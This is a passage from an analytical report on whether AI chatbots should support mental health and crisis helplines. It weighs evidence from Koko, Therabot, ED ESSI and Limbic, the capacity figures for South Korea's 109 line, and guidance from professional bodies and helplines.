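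It is less clear how much a reply's label, human or AI, matters compared with its words. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied both in *AI can help people feel heard*. Recipients felt more heard after AI replies than after human ones, but less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

These exchanges were all brief. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with 296 first-semester students, which gives better evidence about continuing contact. Each student texted a random fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reported that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in the other two groups.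 That the texting partners were human may not be the whole reason for the difference. They were also new to university and had troubles of their own to share, which makes them more like NEDA's volunteers than like professional counsellors.

### People who prefer a machine

For some people, a human listener is a drawback. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. In three studies, 63% to 76% chose the AI, mainly because they expected it to judge them less. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' first three studies had instead chosen a human 57% to 62% of the time, but they only read a prepared reply and did not have to tell a stranger anything.

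In two of their studies, Shi and colleagues then assigned partners at random, so many people didn't get the one they had chosen. After five minutes of texting, only participants who had chosen the AI and got it rated their conversations clearly higher than those who texted with a person did. Participants who had wanted a person but got the AI found it no more empathic than a human stranger, even though another language model judged the AI's replies to both groups equally empathic. So the high ratings for AI empathy may depend largely on who agrees to use it.

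The human listeners in this experiment were other participants, not trained volunteers, and they disappointed participants who had hoped to talk to a human. But they were also much less judgemental than participants had expected. A shy person who avoids a helpline for fear of judgement may therefore be overestimating how much they would be judged, which one conversation would correct.

Talking to the AI made people more likely to choose it again, even if they had first wanted a person. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70% chose it for a future conversation, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues also studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for 28 days, and found a similar shift towards AI and away from people when the conversations were personal. If a charity sends everyone to a chatbot first, fewer of them might later ask for a volunteer, but the charity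 shouldn't take this as proof that they never needed one.

### Koko's test of AI-written support

Koko is a non-profit service where people describe a problem and other users write back. In October 2022 it let these helpers draft replies with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and then send, edit or reject them. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter on 6 January 2023 that the service had supported about 4,000 people this way.

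According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris wrote that users rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those written by people alone, and that response times halved to well under a minute. He added that the approach "didn't work" once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers concluded that Koko had secretly given distressed people messages from a machine and told them only later.

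Morris said they had misunderstood, and that the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team, who had ended the test after a few days because the messages "felt kind of sterile". He told Gizmodo that Koko had explained the feature to users when they joined, and that each assisted message included the words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

If Morris's clarification is right, the tweet that caused the uproar describes the impression of a few people who ran the service, not how users reacted to learning about the AI. His figures are also weak evidence that AI improved the messages, because helpers decided when to use it and may have used it on the easier posts.

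The clarification is a better answer to the charge of secrecy than to the charge that users had no real choice. Morris called the feature opt-in, but *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) reported that recipients could refuse an AI-assisted message only by not reading it. The note didn't explain what the bot had done. Leslie Wolf, a law professor who teaches research ethics, worried about how little Koko had told people. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that anyone who goes beyond standard care should "overly disclose", because people who seek mental health support are vulnerable.

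Critics also objected that no ethics board had reviewed the experiment beforehand. Morris said it was exempt from informed consent, according to the AI Incident Database. Gizmodo reported that Koko, as a private service outside formal medicine, did not need a board's approval. That may settle the legal question, but an independent reviewer could have asked why recipients had no way to refuse. The TalkLife trial shows that researchers can study AI-assisted replies without sending any to people in distress. Koko's experiment had the advantage of ratings from real recipients, but Koko could still have collected these after asking for their consent.

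### Telling users and asking them

Disclosure means telling users what they are dealing with, while consent also requires that they can say no and still get help. Koko's note was a form of disclosure, but it came too late for consent. By the time users saw it, GPT-3 had already received the post describing their problem in order to draft a reply.

Koko could have asked users before they posted: "The person who answers you may use a computer program to help write the reply. Is that all right?" Anyone who said no would have received a reply in a helper's own words, perhaps after a longer wait. Long terms of service are a poor substitute because, as Neville (2025) points out in *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, people in crisis may be unable to read or fully understand them.

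Users have a reason to want to know whether a person or an AI wrote a message, even if the AI's message is just as good. They may tell a volunteer things they would not tell a machine, or the reverse. They may also rely on what a message implies about its author. In an example that Morris posted, GPT-3 told someone who was struggling to become a better person that it is hard to "make changes in our lives". Another Koko user who wrote that would be admitting to the same difficulty, but GPT-3 has no such life to change.

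The strongest argument against disclosure is that it can spoil help that works. Neville describes a "transparency dilemma", in which telling people about AI reduces their trust, but hiding it reduces their trust more if they find out. The experiments suggest that the loss from disclosure is moderate. Labels removed about half of the AI's lead over the crisis volunteers, and raters still preferred the AI's replies. Secrecy also harms everyone else on a helpline, because users who suspect AI think less of messages that people really wrote.

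An organisation can sincerely promise support without AI, and its helpers can still break that promise. Volunteers at Crisis Text Line told Neville that they used ChatGPT to proofread or to look up advice, and one pasted in parts of real conversations to get suggested replies. These volunteers may only want to help, but texters haven't agreed to receive advice from an AI or to have their messages shared with another company. Trans Lifeline promises support without AI. To keep that promise, a helpline has to give its volunteers clear rules and good approved material, so that they have less reason to look elsewhere.

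Consent also covers what happens to a conversation afterwards. In 2022 reporters revealed that Crisis Text Line had shared anonymised conversation data with Loris.ai, a for-profit spin-off that made customer service software. Crisis Text Line hoped its share of the profits would help fund its work, but it ended the arrangement after public criticism. Talking to a person had not protected the texters from having their words used in a way they didn't expect.

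### Should only people answer crisis contacts?

The case for a human-only crisis line can be set out in five premises:

1. Someone in a crisis may need another person to act, as well as to reply.
2. A trained person is better than a chatbot at noticing when that moment has come.
3. It helps people in a crisis to know that a person is listening, and a chatbot cannot honestly offer this.
4. People in a crisis are in no state to consent to talking to a machine.
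5. There are enough trained people to answer everyone.

The need for a person who can act is hard to dispute, because 988 counsellors sometimes send emergency help without a caller's consent, and someone has to take responsibility for that decision. But that person doesn't have to write every message, so a chatbot with a working hand-off to a human would meet the need.

It is less certain that people are better at noticing danger. Responders work long nights and lose concentration, whereas "AI doesn't get tired", as Ovsyannikova said in the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*. That is a fair point, but her experiments tested compassion, not the detection of danger. To find out, researchers would have to give trained responders and a chatbot the same crisis conversations and count how many people in danger each missed. Until a chatbot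 passes such a test, a crisis line has good reason to rely on its responders.

The label experiments support the value of a human presence, though their participants were not in crisis. Neville also cites a 2022 Australian survey in which the public and users of Lifeline, a large crisis service, overwhelmingly preferred a real person. About half said they would be less likely to use the service if it relied on automated technology. Attitudes may have changed since ChatGPT appeared. The strongest counterargument is that a human-only line also turns away people who are too ashamed to tell a person. Offering them a chatbot may be better than insisting on a conversation they will avoid.

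Some users may be too distressed to decide whether to talk to a chatbot, so the default matters. If a service connects everyone to a person unless they ask for the chatbot, those users will get a person, and anyone who prefers the chatbot can still choose it. This answers the objection about consent without forbidding the chatbot, but it rules out NEDA's plan, which would have left users without the option of talking to a person.

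The first four premises therefore justify making a human the default and having a responder who can step in at any time, but not banning chatbots for people who ask for them. That default depends on having enough responders to avoid waits like those at NEDA's helpline. Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants chose to wait for a person, but they were in a study and had little to lose by waiting.

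## Is a chatbot better than no answer?

South Korea's suicide prevention line, 109, has too few counsellors to answer even half its calls. In the first three months of 2026 it received an average of 1,118 calls a day and answered 532, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Not Missing a Single Call*. A rule that people in crisis should reach a human by default does not help the people whose calls go unanswered.

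The manager of such a line could argue for a chatbot as follows. Many people who ask for help get no answer, which harms them, and nobody can hire enough counsellors. A chatbot would do these people more good than harm, even if a counsellor would do better.

This is a good argument because the chatbot only has to be better than no answer. But it leaves open whether the chatbot should work alongside counsellors or replace them, and the evidence for those two plans is very different.

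### Unanswered calls and what they cost

Many people who need mental health care don't get it or wait months for it. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* cites estimates that fewer than half of adults with a mental illness get any treatment, even in rich countries, and that waits for services average more than three months. In England, 31% of referrals to the health service's talking therapies in 2021–22 dropped off the waiting list before treatment began.

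By one estimate, 58% of people with clinical-level problems don't seek professional help. Hiring more counsellors would not be enough to reach them, but a chatbot might reach a few. *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19* describes earlier research in which a referral chatbot increased referrals overall, and especially among groups such as bisexual and non-binary people.

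The harm of getting no answer is harder to measure, partly because services often don't try. South Korea also runs a suicide prevention text service, meant to be easier for young people to use. Ahn (2026) reported in the newspaper Hankyoreh that the service has 15 counsellors and that people who texted it between January and August 2026 waited an average of 20 minutes for a reply. The foundation that runs it doesn't count the people who give up. Its head told parliament that anonymity makes them hard to identify. The lawmaker who raised the problem, Kim Kyo-heung, suggested asking texters at the start whether the service may contact them again if the conversation breaks off.

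There is some indirect evidence that delayed or inadequate help does harm. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which people who waited longer for eating disorder treatment were more likely to drop out of it later. In November 2026, Korean media reported the death of a man in his fifties who had asked the 109 crisis line for help several times without getting adequate support. His case can't show that an answered call would have saved him, but running a crisis line makes little sense unless you believe that answering makes a difference.

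Still, some callers who get no answer try again an hour later, and others ring another service or a friend. Many now open ChatGPT. The 586 unanswered calls therefore left fewer than 586 people without help. By late 2026, a charity's chatbot has to be better than the one already on the caller's phone, which is harder than being better than no answer.

### ED ESSI, Therabot and Limbic

Three studies give the best evidence on whether automated help does more good than harm. Sharp and colleagues tested ED ESSI, a rule-based chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a generative chatbot built at Dartmouth College. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues,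 2023) studied a chatbot from Limbic that takes referrals for England's talking therapies.

| | ED ESSI | Therabot | Limbic's referral chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 people on waiting lists in Australia | 210 US adults | 64,862 patients in England |
| Comparison | Information sheets | Waiting list | Other referral routes, without random assignment |
| Main result | Eating disorder score fell from 4.0 to 3.1, against 4.0 to 3.7 | Users' depressive symptoms fell by 51% | Assessments took 12.7 fewer minutes |
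| People behind it | Staff who followed up alerts, and a psychologist at the end of the wait | Staff who checked conversations and stepped in | A clinician who carried out the assessment |

The chatbot ED ESSI delivers a single half-hour session of conversation, short videos and exercises. It covers the effects of starvation, the cycle that keeps an eating disorder going, and regular eating. Sharp and colleagues gave 30 people the chatbot and gave another 30 people links to information sheets on the same topics, which took about as long to read. The main outcome was the score on a questionnaire, from 0 to 6. A score of 3 helps qualify an Australian for a specialised treatment plan.

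After one month, the average score was 3.5 in the chatbot group and 3.9 in the other group. About half of each group had started seeing a psychologist by then, which makes this comparison more useful than the later one. After three months, 28 of the 30 chatbot users had started treatment, compared with 21 of the others, so therapy may explain some of the difference at that point.

Sharp and colleagues suggest that the early improvement made chatbot users more willing to begin treatment. That may be true, since four of the nine people in the other group who had not started treatment mentioned doubts about their ability to recover. But all 11 people who had not started, in either group, said they couldn't afford it, and half an hour with a chatbot would not have changed that. In groups this small, a few people's finances could have produced much of the difference in how many started treatment.

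The trial found no harm, but the researchers had excluded people whom family doctors identified as being at high medical or psychiatric risk. ED ESSI's risk alert went off once, and the team contacted the participant, who had triggered it by accident. Among 30 users, a harm that affects one in 20 would have about a one in five chance of not appearing. Everyone in the trial was also offered treatment within three months, so ED ESSI helped people who were already due to see a psychologist.

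### The staff behind Therabot

Therabot is closer to what an overstretched helpline might want, because people can write to it about anything at any hour. Heinz and colleagues gave it to 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put another 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. Users sent an average of 260 messages each and spent about six hours with it.

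Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety. Among users at risk of an eating disorder, concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, and people on waiting lists often improve too, so Therabot's effect was probably smaller. Therabot still helped, since users improved significantly more than the waiting list group in all three conditions.

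Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, had also worked on Tessa's trial. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), he called Therabot's results comparable to those of the best outpatient therapy. The Therabot trial had no therapy group, so he was comparing its participants with people in other studies, who may have been more or less ill. But he pointed out that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Most of them won't get the best outpatient therapy, and nearly three quarters of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment.

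Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected unsuitable replies, such as medical advice, 13 times. That is about one intervention for every four users. At the same rate, a service with 10,000 users would need about 2,600 interventions in eight weeks, or 47 a day. A crisis line with too few staff to answer its calls would have trouble finding people to handle these interventions, though it would need far fewer people than it would to talk to all 10,000 users.

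Heinz said in 2025 that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health entirely on its own. The newest models are safer than those available then, but Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the warning that such systems can become dangerous in a crisis without clinicians' oversight. The trial supports using a supervised chatbot, but it gives no estimate of what would have happened to the people in those 28 incidents without supervision.

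### What Limbic's chatbot saved

Limbic's referral chatbot appears on a service's website, checks that the patient is eligible and asks about their symptoms, but offers no treatment. Unlike Kaiser's e-visit, it includes the PHQ-9 question on thoughts of death and self-harm. The service uses the answers to decide how long the patient's appointment should be, and a clinician then does the assessment.

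Rollwage and colleagues compared 21,568 patients who came through the chatbot with 43,294 who came by phone, web form, family doctor or another route. Assessments averaged 41.6 minutes for the chatbot group and 54.4 for the rest. If the chatbot caused the whole difference, it saved clinicians roughly 4,600 hours over ten months. Dropout was also lower in the chatbot group, at 21.9% compared with 26.7%.

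Among patients who finished treatment, 58% of the chatbot group recovered, against 27.4% of the others. That gap looks too large for the chatbot to have caused, since a better referral form is unlikely to double the success rate of therapy that starts two months later. Rollwage and colleagues attribute the gap to the clinical information the chatbot passed on, but 46.9% of chatbot users who skipped the clinical questions also recovered. That leaves nearly two thirds of the gap unexplained, although only 153 such patients finished treatment.

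The most likely other explanation is that people who refer themselves through a website differ from people whose doctor refers them. The study adjusted for the severity of their illness but had no information on the comparison group's age or background, and no way to measure motivation. Limbic's staff helped write the study, and they point to a separate one in which whole services improved after adopting the chatbot, compared with similar services that had not. If that result holds up, differences between the patients can't be the whole explanation.

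The waiting times are the most informative result for an overstretched service. Chatbot users waited 75.6 days for their first treatment session, and other patients waited 80.6 days. Faster intake made little difference to the wait because patients were mainly waiting for therapists.

In all three studies the software worked alongside people. *Digital and AI tools in mental health care* (Centre for Mental Health, November 2026), a British briefing, likewise finds established evidence for tools that support human contact when a clinician or support worker has already identified the need. None of this evidence shows that an unsupervised chatbot is safe for an anonymous caller whom nobody has assessed.

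### Could 109 hire enough counsellors?

On 31 May 2026 South Korea's health ministry announced that it would raise the number of counsellors from 103 to 200 and have the new ones working by October. Existing staff could handle at most 580 calls a day, or about 5.6 per counsellor. At that rate, 200 counsellors could handle about 1,126 calls a day, only eight more than the average demand.

That margin is too small because calls don't arrive evenly, and a counsellor who is free in the morning can't take a call that comes at midnight. The ministry said that 63.5% of demand comes between 4 p.m. and 3 a.m., which works out at about 65 calls an hour, compared with 31 during the rest of the day. In early 2026 counsellors handled 92% of their theoretical maximum. If 200 counsellors did the same, they would take about 1,033 calls and miss 85, which is still far better than missing 586.

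Demand could also change once people expect an answer. Calls rose by 46% in 2024, when the government merged several lines into the single number 109, and by almost 10% the next year. Another 10% rise would bring the total to 1,230 calls a day. But some of the current calls must be repeat attempts by people who didn't get through, and these would disappear.

The ministry planned to use AI to write up the calls. Counsellors spend 20 minutes on a report after each conversation, and software due in November was meant to cut this to five. If they work eight-hour shifts five days a week, the line's capacity implies roughly an hour per call, including the report. Saving 15 minutes would let each counsellor take about a third more calls, raising the capacity of 200 counsellors to around 1,500 calls a day. Even half that gain would give the line a margin that hiring alone does not.

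The full gain is unlikely, because a counsellor who has just talked someone out of suicide may need part of those 20 minutes to recover. *A call center model for online mental health support* (2022), which simulates a helpline's waiting times, counts a cool-down period after each conversation as part of the work. If managers fill every saved minute with another call, they may lose counsellors faster than they can train them.

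Other measures in the plan needed no new technology. From June, callers on hold could choose to be transferred to counsellors at Lifeline, a charity with long experience in suicide prevention. From July, a rapid response team was to check whether anyone on hold was in immediate danger.

The hiring took longer than planned. In July the government sent nine volunteers to 109 for a month to fill gaps until new counsellors arrived (Edaily, July 2026). The ministry expected no lull in demand, with about 1,000 contacts a day even over the Chuseok holiday in September (Edaily, September 2026). On 16 November, after the reports of the man's death, President Lee Jae Myung wrote that the increase from 103 to 200 was still under way and that he would press to speed it up, according to Yi (2026) in the newspaper Segye Ilbo.

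Keeping counsellors may be as hard as finding them. Koo (2026) found through a freedom of information request that all 102 people answering the 109 hotline in April were on open-ended contracts rather than regular staff terms. Counsellors said they needed more job security to build up expertise. The ministry has promised better allowances and a programme against burnout.

So at least a national line with a president behind it can hire enough people, but hiring is slow. If the line had kept missing 586 calls a day from the start of June until the president's message, it would have missed about 99,000. The true number is probably lower, because Lifeline was taking some callers and the ministry planned to bring in new counsellors in stages. This delay is the best reason to consider a chatbot even where there is money for counsellors.

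### What a chatbot does to the queue

Borneo Bulletin's *Seoul sets ambitious target to halve suicide rate by 2030* reported that the city planned to raise the staff of its own 24-hour line from 12 to 30 by 2026 and add text messaging and a chatbot. In February 2026 the Korea Herald described a plan for a chatbot called Maeumi to talk to callers before a counsellor answers.

Talking to a chatbot while waiting can change who gets through to a human counsellor. *When AI Listens First* (2026) mathematically models a helpline where every caller first talks to a generative AI system, which is meant to assess their risk and comfort them. The system can pass callers on to human counsellors, but these are in short supply, so callers may have to wait, and some give up. In this model, an AI that assesses risk more accurately or gives better support doesn't always improve the helpline's overall results.

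As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 people call in an evening, 20 of them in danger, and the counsellors have time for 50. They answer callers in no particular order, and the other 50 give up.

| First contact | Callers waiting for a counsellor | In danger among them | In danger who reach a counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| AI that passes on half the callers | 50 | 16 | 16 |
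| More cautious AI | 80 | 19 | 12 |
| First AI, but 30 more callers ask for a person | 80 | 16 | 10 |

The more cautious AI misses one person in danger, while the first one misses four. But it also passes on many callers who are not in danger, and they take up the counsellors' time. In the last row, the AI is so encouraging that 30 callers who would have ended the conversation there decide to talk to a counsellor as well. This helps nobody in danger, and the queue returns to its original length. If the AI's support had settled those callers' problems, the queue would have stayed short.

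Counsellors can prevent much of the damage by taking the most urgent callers first. With a perfect ranking, the more cautious AI would get all 19 people to a counsellor. But real rankings contain errors, and someone the AI wrongly puts at the back may wait longer than they would have without the AI. A helpline should therefore let callers keep their place in the queue while they talk to a chatbot, and have staff check on those who have waited longest.

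*When AI Listens First* also concludes that, under fairly mild conditions, developers should put all their effort into either triage or emotional support rather than split it between them. The choice depends on how effective each is and how much they reinforce each other. This is a good reason not to assume that a balanced system is best, but it doesn't justify launching a chatbot that is unkind or ignores danger. A helpline needs a minimum of both triage and emotional support before it starts to optimise.

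The model is deliberately simple, and its predictions depend on numbers few helplines have, such as how many callers hang up on a machine and how many no longer need a counsellor after talking to it. The 2022 model of helpline waiting times did not include AI, but its makers found that it accurately reproduced the real waits recorded by the Dutch line 113 Suicide Prevention. *From Waitlists to Well-Being* (Cai, Likvornik and Zychlinski, 2026) models queues in a different setting, where supervised AI supports patients on therapy waiting lists.

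Seoul could supply some of the missing numbers by recording how many callers leave while talking to Maeumi, how many of those call back, and how long people in danger wait for a counsellor with and without it. Turning Maeumi on only in alternate weeks would make the comparison much fairer than looking at the months before and after its launch.

### Adding a chatbot and closing a line

To justify adding a chatbot, a service needs to show that some people now get no answer and that the chatbot is better for them than whatever they would do instead. It doesn't need to show that hiring is impossible. Some people do go unanswered, and this probably harms them. Whether a chatbot does more good than harm depends on the chatbot. The evidence favours a narrow scripted tool such as ED ESSI, or a generative one supported by staff.

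Even if a chatbot misses some callers in danger, it can help by identifying others whose calls would have gone unanswered, provided that someone responds to its alarms. At 109, the rapid response team could do this.

The case for closing a line is much weaker, because most of the people it affects would otherwise have talked to a human. Suppose a conversation with a counsellor is worth 1, a conversation with a chatbot 0.3, and an unanswered call 0. On 109's figures, the counsellors alone then provide 532 units of help a day. If a chatbot takes the 586 calls they miss, the total rises to about 708. If the chatbot replaces the counsellors and takes every call, the total falls to about 335.

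Replacing the line with a chatbot would be better than leaving the line as it is only if the chatbot were at least 0.48 times as helpful as a counsellor. It would be better than keeping both only if the chatbot were more helpful than a counsellor. We can't work out how helpful a chatbot is relative to a counsellor from any of the three studies, because none compared a chatbot with a person doing the same job. An average would also obscure the rare calls in which a counsellor sends an ambulance, where a chatbot with no staff to step in may be no help at all.

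NEDA's long waits therefore justified offering something to people who were waiting, but not removing the volunteers who were answering others. NEDA didn't have to close the helpline to pay for the chatbot, Tessa, because it was free.

Lack of money can still force a helpline to choose between a chatbot and no answer. Many helplines are underfunded, and companies market AI to them as a "silver bullet", as the Social Science Research Council puts it. If a charity can no longer pay for its line, a chatbot may be better than a number nobody answers. But a chatbot left on its own should do less than one with staff behind it, because nobody will be there to correct it. A charity could defensibly offer a scripted guide to other services where people answer. Running Therabot unsupervised would not be defensible, because its own makers needed staff ready to step in.

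## How professional bodies and helplines responded

Most professional bodies and helplines agree that a chatbot should not handle a crisis alone, but few can make anyone follow that rule. An accreditor can withhold approval from a crisis line that breaks its standards, while a professional association can only advise charities and software companies. Many charities have published their own positions. Eating disorder organisations do not appear to have issued any guidance on chatbots after Tessa, so a charity like NEDA would have to rely on advice about mental health in general.

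### Binding rules for crisis lines

The minimum standards for joining the 988 Lifeline don't mention AI, but they are written for centres where trained people do the answering. A centre isn't allowed to forward its calls to a third party, which would probably rule out a vendor's voice bot. It is less clear whether the standards allow a chatbot that greets people on the text line and then passes them to a counsellor.

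The standards also forbid centres from triaging people by risk to cope with high demand. Other services do this. In CrisisTalk's *Crisis Jam Chat Transcript* (2023), a record of messages from an online meeting, a participant who appears to work for Crisis Text Line wrote that it had long used machine learning to get the highest-risk texters to a counsellor first. The 988 rule protects people whose danger the software would miss. It makes sense if nearly everyone gets an answer quickly, but much less sense on a line like South Korea's 109, where half the callers got no answer.

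The American Association of Suicidology, one of the bodies approved to accredit 988 centres, has a rule specifically about AI in its *Accreditation standards* (2024). Any crisis programme that uses AI to support people in crisis must make someone responsible for evaluating the AI's effectiveness and "model drift", meaning changes in its performance over time. Trained crisis specialists with at least 40 hours of preparation must still answer the calls.

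If NEDA had been under such a rule in 2022, someone there would have had the job of noticing that Tessa had changed. But the rule is weaker than change control, because it calls for evaluation without giving that person the power to approve upgrades beforehand. It may not cover scripted chatbots, which many people wouldn't call AI. It also binds only the centres that choose this accreditor, and 988 accepts several others. Accreditation lasts three years, although the American Association of Suicidology also accepts complaints from the public about accredited lines.

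### The psychologists' advisory

The American Psychological Association, the main professional body for US psychologists, first complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It wrote in December 2024 that makers of generative chatbots did not have to show any evidence of safety or effectiveness. Harris (2025), who quotes the letter, cites Tessa as an earlier case of a chatbot giving harmful information.

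A year later, the American Psychological Association published its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) for the public, clinicians, developers and policymakers. The advisory covers chatbots and wellness apps that people use for their mental health, including apps without AI, so it would have applied to Tessa both before and after the vendor's upgrade. It does not cover software that clinicians use in their own work.

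The association's main recommendation is that people should not use these products in place of a qualified professional, although they may be suitable alongside ongoing therapy. It describes the products' ability to manage a crisis as "limited and unpredictable". It wants developers to tell users clearly and repeatedly that they are talking to an AI, to submit mental health products to independent audits before release, and to have people keep reading a representative sample of conversations afterwards. It also says products should have a tested way of directing users in danger to human help.

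This advice leaves out people who have no therapist, though they have the most to gain from a chatbot. The expert panel recognized this gap, and its research questions include whether AI can safely support patients on long waiting lists and what part it should play in crisis care. ED ESSI, the scripted chatbot for people awaiting eating disorder treatment, offers encouraging but limited evidence on the first question.

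The association also recommends limiting a chatbot's memory so that users don't come to believe they have a continuing relationship with it. This is sensible for a companion app, but it could make a crisis service worse because the chatbot couldn't follow up on suicidal thoughts a user had mentioned the week before.

### What practitioners report

The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 licensed psychologists in April 2026 and published the results that June. *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 93% had concerns about certain patients using chatbots, but 54% were comfortable with some patients doing so. Forty per cent were optimistic that chatbots could help when no professional was available.

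Among psychologists whose patients held ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had noticed or heard that patients felt supported, 36% reported that patients were becoming dependent, and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions. These are percentages of psychologists, and the share of patients affected could be far smaller. If each psychologist had ten such patients, and 15% of the psychologists had seen one case each, 1.5% of the patients would have been affected. Even in those cases, the chatbot might not have caused the problem. The response rate was 6.3%, according to epocrates, a medical information service, and psychologists with strong views were probably more likely to reply.

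*Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports on the British Psychological Society's much smaller poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists. About 70% were somewhat or very concerned about clients using AI for mental health support. Respondents worried about the lack of clinical oversight (88%), inaccurate information (87%) and overreliance (about 80%), and 76% said AI was harming clients' wellbeing.

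Even if the 197 were a random sample, the 70% figure would have a margin of error of more than six percentage points. Members who choose to answer a poll about AI may also be more worried than those who ignore it. More respondents named a particular worry than said they were somewhat or very concerned overall, so some of those worries may have been slight, or the percentages may refer to only part of the sample. The 49% increase in clients using AI is hard to interpret without counts from both years. Some of the increase may reflect clients becoming more willing to mention AI, or therapists starting to ask.

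*Therapists warn of dangers as children turn to AI*, from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, reports a larger survey of nearly 3,000 members, 28% of whom had heard from clients about unhelpful guidance from AI. That is well below the 76% in the smaller poll, which asked a less specific question. The charity Mind (2026) had received no safeguarding concerns about AI before 2026, but nearly 10% of those it received that year were about AI. Both findings make it likely that some people are being harmed, but neither shows how common this is among users.

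Only psychiatrists have given a professional opinion specifically on AI for eating disorders. In the American Psychiatric Association's *AI Member Survey Infographic* (2026), a survey of more than 2,000 members in the US and Canada, 59% said AI would not be useful for treating eating disorders. They may be right about severe illness, which can need close medical supervision. But few of them are likely to specialise in eating disorders, and the early trials of ED ESSI and Therabot were more promising than their answer suggests. The question was also about treatment, so the answers don't show whether a helpline chatbot could safely give out clinic addresses.

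### What the helplines decided

Samaritans, a British and Irish charity whose volunteers listen to people in distress, suggests using chatbots for limited tasks such as exploring support options, preparing for a conversation with a professional, or finding grounding exercises (Samaritans, 2026). It says they shouldn't replace human connection in a crisis, partly because AI "won't be able to hear the crack in your voice". The same limitation applies to any typed conversation, including the emails that Samaritans volunteers answer.

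Through its Online Excellence Programme, Samaritans advises technology companies on how to support users who self-harm or have suicidal feelings. It is also pressing for Britain's Online Safety Act to cover chatbots. Samaritans therefore has some influence over the products people already use without offering its own chatbot.

The National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), a US charity, is developing tests of AI tools with the psychiatrist John Torous. The team collects the tools' replies to everyday mental health questions. Clinicians and people who have experienced mental illness then review the replies for safety, accuracy, respect and attention to privacy. NAMI plans to publish comparisons showing, for example, which tools give correct information about crisis lines. It says it will not endorse any tool, and that trained volunteers and staff will keep answering its HelpLine.

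Torous told Hepburn, in *AI without proper guardrails risks vulnerable populations*, that a chatbot usually refers users elsewhere if they say outright that they are suicidal. If NAMI tested only with such direct messages, most products would look safe, so its tests will also need to include hints and long conversations.

Helplines in other countries have taken similar positions. Distress Centre Calgary's *AI Chatbots vs. Human* accepts that AI can share coping strategies and direct people to crisis lines. But trained responders still answer every call, chat and text to the Canadian service, which more than 164,000 people contacted in 2024.

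Child Helpline International, a network of more than 150 helplines, has given its members the most practical advice. Its *AI Guidelines* (2026) say that AI bots are unsuitable for emergencies and that helplines should be open about their own use of AI. They also say that counsellors should be ready to answer honestly when a child asks whether they are talking to a real person. The guidelines are not binding, but the network notes that in some countries they may be the only guidance its members have.

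The network also recommends that helplines ask children, where appropriate, whether they have talked to an AI about their problem, and record which product they used and whether it gave harmful instructions. If many helplines did this in the same way, they could find out which chatbots cause the most trouble. Each helpline would also name someone to report harmful replies to the companies.

Helplines still have little say over how chatbots refer people to them. In the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *Global Health Leaders Call for Suicide Prevention* (2026), Margaret Meagher of Crisis Text Line welcomed these new referral routes but complained that they were forming "without coordination, clinical standards, or resources".

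### Low-risk support and work with developers

These organisations broadly agree about crises, honesty with users and the need for safeguards, but they agree less about what a chatbot may do for someone who is not in danger. The psychologists' advisory allows chatbots as an addition to therapy. The American Medical Association sees a wider use. *AMA urges safeguards for AI mental health tools* (Health Policy Institute of Ohio, 2026) reports that the association told members of Congress that "well-designed, purpose-built" tools could help patients who would otherwise struggle to get care. The association also warned of serious risks where safety protocols are missing. Samaritans and the Calgary centre accept simple coping exercises for people with no therapist, while NAMI accepts general information but does not endorse AI for treatment.

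They also differ on how closely to work with developers. The psychologists want members of their profession to help design safety features, and Samaritans already advises companies. NAMI will let developers use its findings but keeps its name off their products. In Britain, *First blueprint to make AI mental health tools safe for users* (Moss, 2025) announced safeguards from the National Counselling and Psychotherapy Society (NCPS), which represents counsellors.

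Professions would be making a mistake if they stayed out of development altogether, because companies would then build chatbots with less clinical knowledge. But when a charity puts its name on a chatbot, people extend their trust in the charity to the product. NEDA put its name on Tessa and could not control its responses to users. A charity can avoid much of that risk by advising on or testing other people's chatbots, as Samaritans and NAMI do.

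### Are the professions defending their own work?

Therapists might lose work to chatbots, so it is reasonable to be suspicious when their associations advise against using them. BACP combined its warning about children and AI with a call for the government to fund more therapy. NCPS's *10 Year Workforce Plan Section 1 Evidence*, a submission about staffing, argues that digital tools must "augment, not replace" human support. Child Helpline International advises its members to present themselves as "the trusted safe alternative". At Kaiser, opposition to AI was part of a contract dispute.

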